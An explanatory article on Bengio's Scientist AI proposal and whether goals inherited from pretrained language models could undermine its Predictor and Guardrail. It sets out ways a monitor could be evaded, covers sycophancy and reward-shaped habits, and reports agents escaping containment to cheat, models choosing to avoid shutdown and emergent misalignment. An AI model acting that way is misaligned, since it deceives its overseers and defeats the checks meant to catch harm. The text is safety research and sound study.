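# Agency inherited from pretrained language models in Scientist AI

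## What a Scientist AI is and where language models come into it

A Scientist AI is a proposed kind of AI that explains and predicts the world but has no goals about what happens in it. Given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it would return a probability, perhaps 0.05, and on request the considerations behind that number. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is its main proponent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act on their own. They expected it to be used for helping human scientists, checking the actions that less trustworthy AI systems propose, and assisting research on more capable AI. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How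 to keep AI in check?*. The work is still under way, and parts of the design exist only as lists of requirements.

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. Building it requires either an existing network with broad knowledge of language and the world, or the money to train one from scratch. Language models are the obvious choice for an existing network.

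### Base, chat and reasoning models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, they start with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), run an enormous amount of text through it, and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Researchers call a model with only this training a base model. A base model will continue a news story from its opening, but it may respond to a question with either an answer or more questions, since real documents contain both.

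Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. It needs far less data and computing power than pretraining because the network has already learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason. To make a chat model, developers fine-tune a base model on example conversations and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or another AI system rate them, and each update makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. To make a reasoning model, they reward success at tasks, such as getting the right final answer to a mathematics problem or writing a program that passes its tests. These models typically write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

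Pretraining scores a language model on how well its probabilities match a fixed text, whereas reinforcement learning scores it on the effects of its outputs, such as pleasing a rater or passing a test.

### The parts of the system

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design. Its central component is the Predictor, a neural network written Q. The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and outputs a single number, Q(y | x), the estimated probability that y is true if x is. It keeps no memory between queries.

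The target for that number is a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts with a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and favors those with shorter descriptions. It then uses a fixed dataset of n records, Dₙ, to shift weight toward the models that make those records likely. The probability of y given x under the reweighted mixture is Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ). Nobody can compute this exactly at this scale, so the network approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call the answers honest in the limited sense that the prior, the data and the class of models fix the target, and no preference about the effects of an answer enters. Such an answer can still be wrong. It also differs from what a language model ordinarily produces, since the probability that "rain" comes next in a sentence about Montreal depends on what people write as well as on the weather.

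LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who submits the claim that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor can return a probability directly, which is 55% in this example. It can also work with the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes intermediate statements relevant to the query. Suppose the Explainer proposes "step Y works with impure ingredients". The Predictor then estimates the probability that this statement is true, and the probability of the toxin claim if it is true and if it is false. If those estimates are 50%, 90% and 20% (these figures are invented), the combined estimate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. In practice the system would draw several sets of such statements and average the results. The extra work should make the estimate more reliable on hard questions, much as a good proof sketch justifies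 more confidence in a conjecture than a glance at it does.

If the Predictor were perfectly consistent, the law of total probability would give the same answer whichever statements the Explainer chose. A real network is only roughly consistent, so the choice has some effect on the result. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) nonetheless argues that the Explainer, which it calls the generator, need not be as neutral as the Predictor, which it calls the estimator. In its view, the Explainer may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, so long as a neutral Predictor weighs them.

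Before the 55% can go to the user, the Scaffold, which is ordinary code around the two networks, queries the Predictor twice more. It requests the probability of an outcome that the designers have marked as harmful, first if the system releases the number and then if it releases nothing. The Predictor in this role is called the Guardrail. In LawZero's example, the probability of harm with release is 30%. LawZero gives no figure for the other case, but if it were 1%, release would raise the odds of harm from 1:99 to 3:7. That is a factor of about 42, or an increase of 3.7 in log-odds, the unit in which Bengio and colleagues write the rule. When the increase reaches a threshold that the designers set, the Scaffold returns a symbol meaning "no prediction" instead of the 55%.

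The same check can screen actions proposed by another AI system. If a Scaffold calls an untrusted agent and allows the actions that pass the Guardrail, the whole system is an agent, even if the Predictor is not. In either arrangement, the same Predictor makes the forecast and checks it. The Predictor can give a low rating to a bad suggestion from the Explainer, but no later step corrects a systematic bias in the Predictor.

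### Agency and the two means of limiting it

Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency in terms of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which is a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

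A system can be goal-directed without acting in any ordinary sense. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a classifier that puts double weight on one class. Its outputs are only probabilities, but the weighting builds a preference into them. If developers count every "harmful" training example twice and the true frequency of harm is p, the training loss −2p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) is smallest when the predicted probability q is 2p/(1 + p). The classifier then gives 18% to a case with a 10% risk and 67% to a case with a 50% risk.

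The design limits two of the three pillars of agency, affordances and goal-directedness, and lets the third, intelligence, grow. Bengio and colleagues argued in their 2025 paper that removing any one pillar would avert most of the danger of losing control, but they restrict two for redundancy, since agency comes in degrees. The Predictor can only produce one number per query, but it still has some affordances because people act on forecasts. A published forecast of a bank run, for example, can help to cause one. Safety therefore relies heavily on limiting goal-directedness, which the design tries to keep out by controlling the training data and the training signal.

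Contextualization controls the data by rewriting training text to separate "source S said X" from "X is true". Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements enter the dataset as facts, in a reserved format called factual syntax. Everything else enters as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain place and time. In an example from Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper, the record is that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true even though the claim is false. The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, one that the data never show directly. The Explainer must include it among the candidate explanations of the record, so training assigns a probability to the claim itself as well as to people's habit of making it. A flood of flat-Earth pages would push an ordinary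 language model toward asserting that the Earth is flat, but in contextualized form the pages would mostly provide information about the people who write them. Expressions of goals are treated the same way. A plea for survival in a novel becomes something a character said, which the Predictor should explain rather than continue. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but offer no finished algorithm for it.

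Consequence invariance requires that training never reward or penalize a Predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers, whether those consequences are observed, predicted or desired. Bengio and colleagues apply this to the training objective, the rule that updates the weights and the choice among saved versions of the network. LawZero explains the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also wants to forecast the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. Rewarding a network for forecasts that came true would likewise teach it to make its forecasts come true, so the builders train against a fixed dataset. Anything they later learn about the effects of deployed answers can enter only as ordinary records in the dataset for a later run. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, and the Guardrail depends on its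 doing so. A stricter mathematical version requires that exchanging futures the prior treats as equally likely leave the course of training unchanged.

### What a fine-tuned component may inherit

Both controls apply only to the training that the builders of a Scientist AI carry out themselves, not to the training that produced the starting weights. A base model has learned from raw text without attribution, and a chat or reasoning model has also been trained with rewards that consequence invariance would forbid or at least make suspect. This matters for LawZero's own plans. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed to build a guardrail in the short term by fine-tuning an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses, and to train from scratch later. Their 2026 specification rules out starting the Predictor from a pretrained model but suggests experiments that do so.

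People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate with each other, and a network that predicts their text well learns how they pursue those purposes. The worry is that the network may also take on some of the purposes, and that a component fine-tuned from it may keep them. The step from modelling purposes to having them is contentious. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model is not goal-directed as a model of its corpus, but becomes so when someone samples text from it in a context that sets a goal, or adds instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that pretraining "plausibly leads to imitating human drives", and that training on human feedback makes this worse by rewarding outputs for their effect on evaluators.

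Recent incidents give the concern some weight. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. Those agents had tools, which makes them very different from a component that returns a number, but a builder looking for a capable starting point would be tempted to use the same kind of model.

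Inherited agency could take three forms, which would look different in the numbers.

A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a language model can write as. The model's training text covers a vast range of people, and the 2025 paper argues that the context leads the model to write as one or another of them. For example, a Predictor fine-tuned from such a model might receive the log of a ship's computer pleading to stay on, followed by the statement "Switching this computer off tonight will endanger the crew". It gives the statement a probability of 0.7. When the same facts come in an engineer's dry note, it gives 0.2. (These numbers and those below are invented.) Only the voice has changed, so the difference suggests that the Predictor is partly continuing the character's side of the story.

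A goal-directed habit is a tendency to choose outputs that serve some outcome, whether or not the tendency comes from a character the model is playing. Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that serves as Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to many users would take a long run of replies, each leaving a user a little more vulnerable and each wrongly judged safe. For example, the Predictor might repeatedly estimate a 2% chance of harm where 6% was right, but only for replies that contributed to the harm. The Guardrail subtracts the log-odds of harm without the reply from the log-odds with it, so an error that shifts both equally cancels out. The errors therefore have to depend on which reply is being assessed, which makes them hard to spot one at a time.

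Rewarded dispositions are those that reinforcement learning has strengthened. Rewarding a model for approval encourages sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A Predictor made from a chat model might give "this bridge design is sound" a probability of 0.6, then raise it to 0.8 once the user adds "I'm confident it is". Some rise can be legitimate, because an experienced engineer's confidence is evidence, but an equal rise for a user who knows nothing about bridges is not. A Predictor made from a reasoning model that was rewarded for passing tests might instead give "this program is correct" a high probability whenever the program passes the visible tests. LawZero expects a phrase like "I believe" to have little effect on its own Predictor, but that expectation depends on the Predictor never having been rewarded for approval, so it does not extend to one made from a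 chat model.

These forms can overlap. A chat model's helpful assistant is itself a persona shaped by raters' approval, so if a Predictor agrees too readily with its user, that behavior could come from either the persona or the reward training.

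## Starting from random or pretrained weights, and what the safety theorem assumes

The first decision in building a Predictor or an Explainer is whether to start from random or pretrained weights. Starting from random weights lets the builder train only on data and objectives that fit the Scientist AI design, but it costs far more and may produce a weaker system. Fine-tuning a network that someone else has pretrained carries over whatever that network learned earlier. LawZero has planned for both, but its formal safety argument assumes a random start.

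### LawZero's plans

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed pursuing both routes in parallel, which they called "anytime preparedness". They did not know how soon dangerous AI agents would arrive, so they wanted the best available safeguard to be ready at any time. The short-term plan's fine-tuned guardrail would learn to generate hypotheses and to turn ordinary text into separate true-or-false statements, so that the system could assign probabilities to claims rather than wordings. They conceded that this guardrail would not be perfectly reliable. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) described a similar sequence at LawZero's launch, starting with open-source models and then scaling up through partnerships with governments or other research institutions.

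The reason Bengio and colleagues gave for training from scratch in the long term was that a model pretrained to imitate people could "implicitly embody human-like agency". They wanted to avoid that by the time AI reaches human-level generality. Training from scratch would also rule out anything left over from earlier reinforcement learning.

In a remark on contextualization in the July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues rule out starting the Predictor from pretrained weights. They reason that the data rarely show directly whether a statement in factual syntax, such as "compound C is toxic", is true, so the network has to learn what such statements mean from their relations to everything else, such as paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory claims from other sources. They call this semantic anchoring and expect it to take a large contextualized dataset. They do not explain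 why this excludes pretrained weights. Presumably the trouble is that a pretrained network already represents such a sentence as something people write, and may go on doing so after fine-tuning has taught it the new format.

The same remark suggests initializing a Predictor from a pretrained language model, fine-tuning it with the Scientist AI objective on contextualized data, and using the result as evidence for the framework's advantages in safety and reasoning accuracy. This experiment could show that the objective and the data improve on ordinary fine-tuning. It would reveal little about the effect of the starting weights unless someone also trained a matching network from random weights on the same data, which is probably affordable only at small scale.

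Bengio and colleagues report no trained Predictor. The July 2026 announcement of their paper, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also names no trained model and describes the experiments as proposals. Neither document states whether LawZero has a prototype or, if it does, which weights it started from.

### Cost and capability

The main reasons to start from pretrained weights are money and knowledge. Bengio and colleagues claim that contextualization only adds information to a text, so a good Predictor could in principle recover ordinary next-token predictions by estimating the probability that a passage continues with any of the texts that begin with a given token. They expect this to work with the same architecture, data and computing power as a standard language model, though they have not tested it. If they are right, a Predictor trained from random weights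 needs roughly a standard pretraining run to match a standard model's knowledge, and its builder must also pay to contextualize the corpus. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put LawZero's initial backing at $30 million, while Be Giant puts it at $40 million. Neither sum seems likely to cover a run at the scale of the leading companies.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues offered a reason to hope that a system could be trained on less real data than a language model needs. Describing how the world works can take far less information than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing Go well takes a large network. A system that had learned a compact model of the world could generate its own training examples, which would reduce its need for real data but not necessarily for computing power. They also noted that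 researchers had so far tried these inference methods only on narrow scientific theories, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

The 2025 plan required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A Predictor trained from scratch on a modest budget would probably have less knowledge than the agents whose actions it screens, and it might approve a dangerous laboratory procedure because it had never learned the relevant chemistry. The 2026 safety argument does not cover errors caused by missing knowledge. On a limited budget, starting from random weights may therefore replace the risk of inherited goals with the risk of a Guardrail that lacks the knowledge to judge the actions it checks.

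Using pretrained weights only for the Explainer does not keep them out of the safety theorem. In the 2026 paper, Q stands for the full prediction, including the average over statements that the Explainer proposed. If an Explainer's choice of statements pushes the combined estimates in a harmful direction, the combination counts as a dangerous Predictor. This compromise is tempting because the 2026 remark excludes pretrained weights only for the Predictor, and because Bengio and colleagues thought in 2025 that language models might be good at proposing hypotheses, since people write a great deal about causes and justifications.

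### The theorem term by term

The main safety result in the 2026 paper, Theorem 5.26, applies at every step t of training:

P(the Predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The probability on the left is over training runs. Two runs on the same data can differ in their random initial weights and in the order of the training examples, so the procedure yields a distribution of possible Predictors.

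Whether a Predictor is "dangerous" depends on a harmful event H that the designers specify, and on a limit A_safe on how much deployment may raise the log-odds of H. Suppose H has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 if the system never answers any query, and A_safe is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A Predictor is then dangerous if deploying it behind the Guardrail would more than double the odds of H, to above about 2 in 10,000. The theorem uses the exact posterior Pₙ for this assessment, so a hazard that the dataset gives no reason to suspect does not count, even if it is real.

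The right-hand side depends on the training loss, which is zero only for a Predictor that matches Pₙ exactly. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible values of the loss into narrow bands of equal width and consider the Predictors in each band separately. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band under the initialization distribution, from which the starting weights are drawn. C_bad is a factor that limits how much training can increase the share in any band, at any step.

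The proof sums the probability of a dangerous Predictor over the loss bands. Suppose that at some step 90% of runs are in a high-loss band where one Predictor in a million was dangerous at initialization, and 10% are in a low-loss band where one in 100 million was. If training can multiply either share by at most 100, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁵. The theorem's bound is slightly looser, at 100 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴. Training can move runs between bands without changing the bound, which matters because training is supposed to lower the loss.

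This is simple algebra. The substantive claim is that both factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

Their argument for a small C_bad is consequence invariance, which means training does not directly favor dangerous Predictors. Training could still increase their share by accident, if something that affects the optimizer, such as gradient size, happened to correlate with danger.

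Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their mental-health example, the Guardrail has to wrongly approve a reply on 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01^10,000 = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence.

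An appendix gives a geometric version, which treats the ways a Predictor can deviate from Pₙ as dimensions of a space and assumes that only a few of them matter for H. If deviations spread evenly over d dimensions, the m harmful ones get an average share of m/d, and the chance of a much larger share falls exponentially with d. With a billion dimensions of which 10,000 matter (invented figures), the chance that half of the total squared deviation falls in those 10,000 is below e to the power of minus 2.5 billion. According to the appendix, the estimate can break down if the harmful deviations lie along directions that the loss barely penalizes.

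This is a demanding claim even for random weights. A randomly initialized network almost never predicts well, so in the low-loss bands R_shell is the share of dangerous Predictors among the very rare random networks that do. Bengio and colleagues give structural reasons to expect this share to be small, but say they have not established that it is for specific scenarios.

### What changes with a pretrained start

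The inequality still holds when the starting weights come from a pretrained model, because the proof does not depend on how the initialization distribution was obtained. It does require that any set of Predictors with zero probability at initialization keeps zero probability later. A builder who downloads a single checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) violates this condition as soon as fine-tuning changes the Predictor, because the initialization distribution contains only that one network. The builder could restore the condition by adding a little random noise to the weights, or by considering the whole range of checkpoints that similar pretraining runs might have produced. R_shell then becomes the largest share of dangerous Predictors among pretrained networks at a given loss.

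The argument that R_shell is small does not hold for pretrained weights. Bengio and colleagues rely on an "unstructured" initialization distribution and observe that it would be very surprising for a randomly initialized Predictor to achieve a complex, dangerous goal. Pretrained weights are structured and encode a great deal about how people pursue goals. Experiments discussed in the next section also give evidence that one persona can produce many different behaviors. If a single disposition can produce all 10,000 errors, the errors are not independent, and multiplying their small probabilities gives the wrong answer.

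A small calculation shows how much this matters. The figures are invented for illustration and come from no source. Suppose that 999 Predictors in 1,000 make each error independently with a probability of 1%, as before. The remaining one carries a disposition that causes each error with a probability of 0.999. The share of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is then

0.999 × 0.01^10,000 + 0.001 × 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0 + 0.001 × 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁸

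| | Makes a given error | Makes all 10,000 errors | Makes at least 9,900 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Predictors err independently | 1.0% | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁹⁵⁵⁹ |
| One in 1,000 has a shared cause | 1.1% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | about 1 in 1,000 |

The two populations have nearly the same error rate on any single query, 1.0% and 1.1%, but their probabilities of producing the full pattern of errors differ by almost 20,000 orders of magnitude. The last column may be more realistic, since a harmful campaign could probably succeed despite an occasional blocked reply. If 9,900 errors are enough, nearly every Predictor with the disposition is dangerous, so the share of dangerous Predictors is about the same as the share with the disposition.

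Bengio and colleagues have a term for this problem in their appendix, which they call initialization distortion. They first imagine a neutral reference distribution, roughly uniform over the Predictors in a loss band, and then let the real initialization distribution put up to e^K times as much probability on dangerous Predictors. In the neutral case K is 0. The bound for a band is the exponential of a sum of four terms:

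- how far training concentrates probability on dangerous Predictors through features visible to the optimizer
- K, the initialization distortion
- the logarithm of the number of distinct error patterns that would produce H
- minus the sparsity of dangerous Predictors under the neutral reference

In the invented example, a neutral probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to a sparsity term of about 46,052. Raising the probability to 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ requires a K of about 46,035, which cancels all but about 17 of that term. The authors hope that the sparsity term will be much larger than the others, but with pretrained weights there is no general reason to expect K to stay small relative to it.

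The paper mentions a way initialization can help. If a new Predictor's log-odds start near zero, it gives everything a probability of about 50% and would rarely produce the very low harm estimates that a dangerous false negative requires. This is true of a fresh network, but the Guardrail compares the log-odds of harm with and without release. If the network always answers 50%, the difference is zero, so the Guardrail would let everything through at any positive threshold. Such a network seems safe mainly because its answers contain no information. A pretrained network lacks this protection because its answers are informative from the start.

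### How the authors could reply

None of this contradicts the theorem, since R_shell is by definition the actual share of dangerous Predictors, whatever causes their errors. Bengio and colleagues considered one kind of shared cause, an inner optimizer, meaning a goal-seeking process that arises inside the network during training. They argue that sustained harm requires a structured pattern of errors, whatever produces it, and that such patterns are rare within any loss band. This is plausible for random weights, because networks that happen to contain such a process are presumably rare too. But the argument gives no estimate of how rare these patterns are when training starts from weights already pretrained on human text.

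They could also say that one in 1,000 is too high, because a general tendency to play down harm would mostly cancel out in the Guardrail's subtraction. The disposition has to lower the estimate specifically for the harmful replies. A persona that sides with the chatbot against whoever is checking it might do that, but most personas in a pretrained model probably would not. This seems like the strongest reply on the numbers, and only measurement can settle it. The 2026 paper suggests searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands, but such a search can only refute a claim that R_shell is small, not confirm it.

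One could also reply that fine-tuning would penalize the disposition, since the design requires training to give real weight to safety-relevant queries, but the penalty could be slight. Suppose the loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from Pₙ, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Suppose also that safety queries make up 1% of training and that a tenth of them are answered with 2% when the right answer is 6%. Each such error adds about 0.027 to the loss on its query, so the average loss rises by less than 0.00003. Ordinary inaccuracy on the other 99% of queries could easily hide that increase.

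Even if fine-tuning did remove the disposition, the theorem's bound would not reflect the improvement. The theorem's limit on enrichment has to hold at every step, including step zero, before training has changed anything. C_bad therefore cannot be less than 1 (unless no Predictor is dangerous at the start), and the theorem's bound can never fall below R_shell. A builder could apply the requirement only to the final step, which would allow a factor below 1, but would then need evidence of how much of the disposition fine-tuning removes.

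The best answer for a pretrained start may be the fallback argument that Bengio and colleagues give in another appendix. The posterior Pₙ depends on the prior and the data, not the initial weights. With enough computation, the Predictor should therefore approach Pₙ from any starting point, and its deployed behavior should approach that of an ideal Guardrail running on Pₙ. This argument requires no claim about R_shell or C_bad, but it holds only if the Predictor actually converges and the ideal Guardrail keeps the risk below A_safe over a whole deployment. Checking each query separately does not guarantee the second condition. The argument also gives no rate of convergence, so a builder who stops after a finite amount of fine-tuning cannot use it to tell how much the initial weights still affect the Predictor.

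### Counting pretraining as part of the run

If a builder counted pretraining as the first phase of a single long training run, that run would start from random weights. R_shell would again be a share among random networks, and the argument that it is small would be as strong as before. But C_bad would have to cover pretraining too, and the argument that C_bad is small depends on requirements that ordinary pretraining breaks.

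Under Requirement 3.25 of the 2026 paper, the Predictor must train only on contextualized data. Pretraining uses raw text, so it trains a network to continue a fictional character's plea for survival rather than explain it. It also has the wrong objective, because Bengio and colleagues require one whose only minimum is Pₙ, while the minimum of next-token training is the distribution of text that people write. Pretraining could raise the share of dangerous Predictors even without rewarding consequences, because it trains the network partly to imitate goal-directed people.

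Requirement 3.36 is the non-mathematical form of consequence invariance. Base-model pretraining arguably satisfies it, since the score depends on a fixed text that no answer can change. Chat training does not, because a rater's approval is an effect of the answer. Rewarding a reasoning model for completing tasks with tools violates it at least as clearly, because the model's outputs change files and programs. Reward for matching a fixed answer key in mathematics is harder to classify, since the key does not depend on what the model does. The requirement also covers the choice among saved checkpoints, so a developer who released the one users liked best would violate it even without reward training.

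In the invented example, counting pretraining as part of training makes the starting share of dangerous networks smaller but requires a correspondingly larger C_bad. If the dangerous share in a band is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ among random networks and 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ after pretraining, C_bad must be at least 4.5 × 10¹⁹⁹⁹². The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so it still holds, but its bound is no better than the 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ obtained by treating the pretrained networks as the starting point.

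This favors a base model over a chat or reasoning model for a builder who cannot afford to train from random weights. A base model violates the theorem's requirements on data and objective, but probably not the one on consequences. If so, its risk comes from what it learned from its training text.

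## Characters and goals a base model learns from text

To predict what people write, a network has to keep track of what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a short story completed by the base model behind Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has quietly been pursuing the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference.

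A network with no representation of David's ambition would have little basis for predicting a lukewarm reference rather than a warm one. To give this ending a high probability, a network has to represent that both of them want the job and that Linda doesn't know David wants it.

A base model can represent David's ambition without having it. Its training loss depends only on the probability it gave to the next words, and the loss is no lower when David gets the job. The same weights predict Linda's emails as readily as David's. If the network itself had an aim, that aim should also show up in text that has nothing to do with David.

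The difference matters less once somebody uses the output. If a user has the base model continue David's email to the hiring committee, the email will serve David's aim and mislead the committee as much as if he had written it. Anyone building a Predictor therefore needs to know whether a character's aim can affect its answers about the world, which are not supposed to come from any character.

### Simulators and selected personas

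One influential answer treats a language model as a simulator. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, trace this view to the writer janus in 2022 and to Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. On this view, the characters that a model writes as are temporary products of role-play. Marks and colleagues also credit Andreas (2022) with the idea that predicting text teaches a network models of agents, including their beliefs and goals. In idealized form, the network's prediction is a weighted average over the characters c who might be writing:

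P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(c | text so far) × P(next word | c, text so far), summed over c

The claim is that a network behaves roughly as if it calculated this sum, whether or not it does so explicitly. The text so far would then determine which characters get weight, and so which aims shape the next word.

The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues in February 2026, extends this to later training. They suggest that pretraining supplies the characters, and that chat training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the strictest version, each fine-tuning example is evidence about who is speaking, and the network gives more weight to characters who would have produced it. Marks and colleagues find this version somewhat too strong, partly because a small share of chat models' internal features are absent from their base models. They support the general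 idea with work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in chat models' internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

If this is right, a builder who fine-tunes a base model to output probabilities also selects a character, perhaps a careful forecaster or an overconfident pundit.

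Beckmann and Butlin ask whether a mind, if there is one, would belong to the model, to the model as it runs on one conversation, or to a persona. They note that the philosopher David Chalmers objects to choosing the model because the same weights behave so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires describes them. They also explain how a character can persist within one context. Each new prediction draws on stored information about every earlier token through separate links. In the model Llama 3 70B, there are about 64,000 of these links by the 101st token. The links end with the context, and the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so a character can affect many of its answers only if the weights favor that character generally or if each query brings it out again.

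### The network itself as the agent

The rival view is that the network has goals of its own and plays its characters to serve them. Marks and colleagues call this the shoggoth view, after a fictional alien creature, pictured as wearing the Assistant as a mask. They contrast it with an "operating system" view, in which the network runs characters as neutrally as a computer runs programs. The shoggoth view is easier to defend for models trained by reinforcement learning, since this training has taught networks with random starting weights to play Go at a superhuman level with no human characters to copy. Marks and colleagues mention only in a footnote the more extreme position that a base model is already an agent and makes predictions for its own ends.

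In an experiment relevant to that position, they wrote prompts in which a person promises to assign one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and stopped the text just before the result. In one version, heads meant a simple probability puzzle, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was continuing the person's text, not the Assistant's. The pattern held over 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails. The base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

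This is evidence against the idea that the base model biases its predictions toward outcomes it favors, but the test is narrow. The researchers chose the tasks based on the finished chat model's preferences, so they would have missed a base model that favored something else. A strategic agent might also have no reason to care about a fictional coin.

### How text about AI changes the AI character

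If characters come from text, changing the text should change them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what they read about AI. The first read ordinary web text. The second read the same text with documents that mentioned AI systems or hostile non-human intelligences removed, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two read ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

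The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action would always help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or passing its own values to a successor. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad action.

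| Pretraining text | Questions matched by synthetic documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that ignored the scenarios would score 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the two options. The ordinary base model's 45% is therefore close to indifference, and is weak evidence of a drive for self-preservation. The 9% and 6% results are more informative because they show that a small amount of text can give the AI character a strong and fairly general tendency.

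Tice and colleagues describe the test as a measure of how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A base model trained on many stories about treacherous AIs might predict treachery from an AI character without any tendency to favor that character's interests. In a Predictor, predicting treachery would mostly produce pessimistic forecasts about AI systems, which is a much smaller problem for a Guardrail than forecasts that serve an AI's interests. The test cannot distinguish predicting treachery from favoring the AI, because in the test the model's prediction of what the character will do is also the character's choice.

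The differences partly remained after the models went through identical chat training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs. Contrary to expectation, the model pretrained on extra stories of misbehavior scored better than the ordinary one after chat training. Each model was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

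In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to add a complete character rather than more stories about AI. They inserted first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. A language model wrote the comments to follow a written list of values. Each comment came after a special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies in chat training. The largest models had 3 billion parameters.

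When the comments ran throughout pretraining, the finished assistants followed the list of values better and ranked truthfulness and justice highest. They also chose the risky action less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Adding the same comments only in the last stage of pretraining did not produce this improvement on the dilemmas, but it did make the assistants harder to trick into harmful answers. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points at 3 billion.

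Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their improvement from documents added in the last 10% of base-model training or less. The most likely reason is that their documents described AIs in situations much like the test, while the comments in the other experiment were general reflections on ordinary documents. Documents added late may be enough to teach a character what to do in familiar situations but not to change its broader values.

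Neither method removes characters. Minder and colleagues describe theirs as adding the desired persona "among a multitude of other personas", and they found that its benefits shrank when chat training did not match the added character. Their method is also an awkward fit for a Scientist AI, because the added character has values, and a Predictor is not supposed to favor good outcomes over bad ones.

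### Emergent misalignment

Characters that a model rarely plays can also become common after a little further training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

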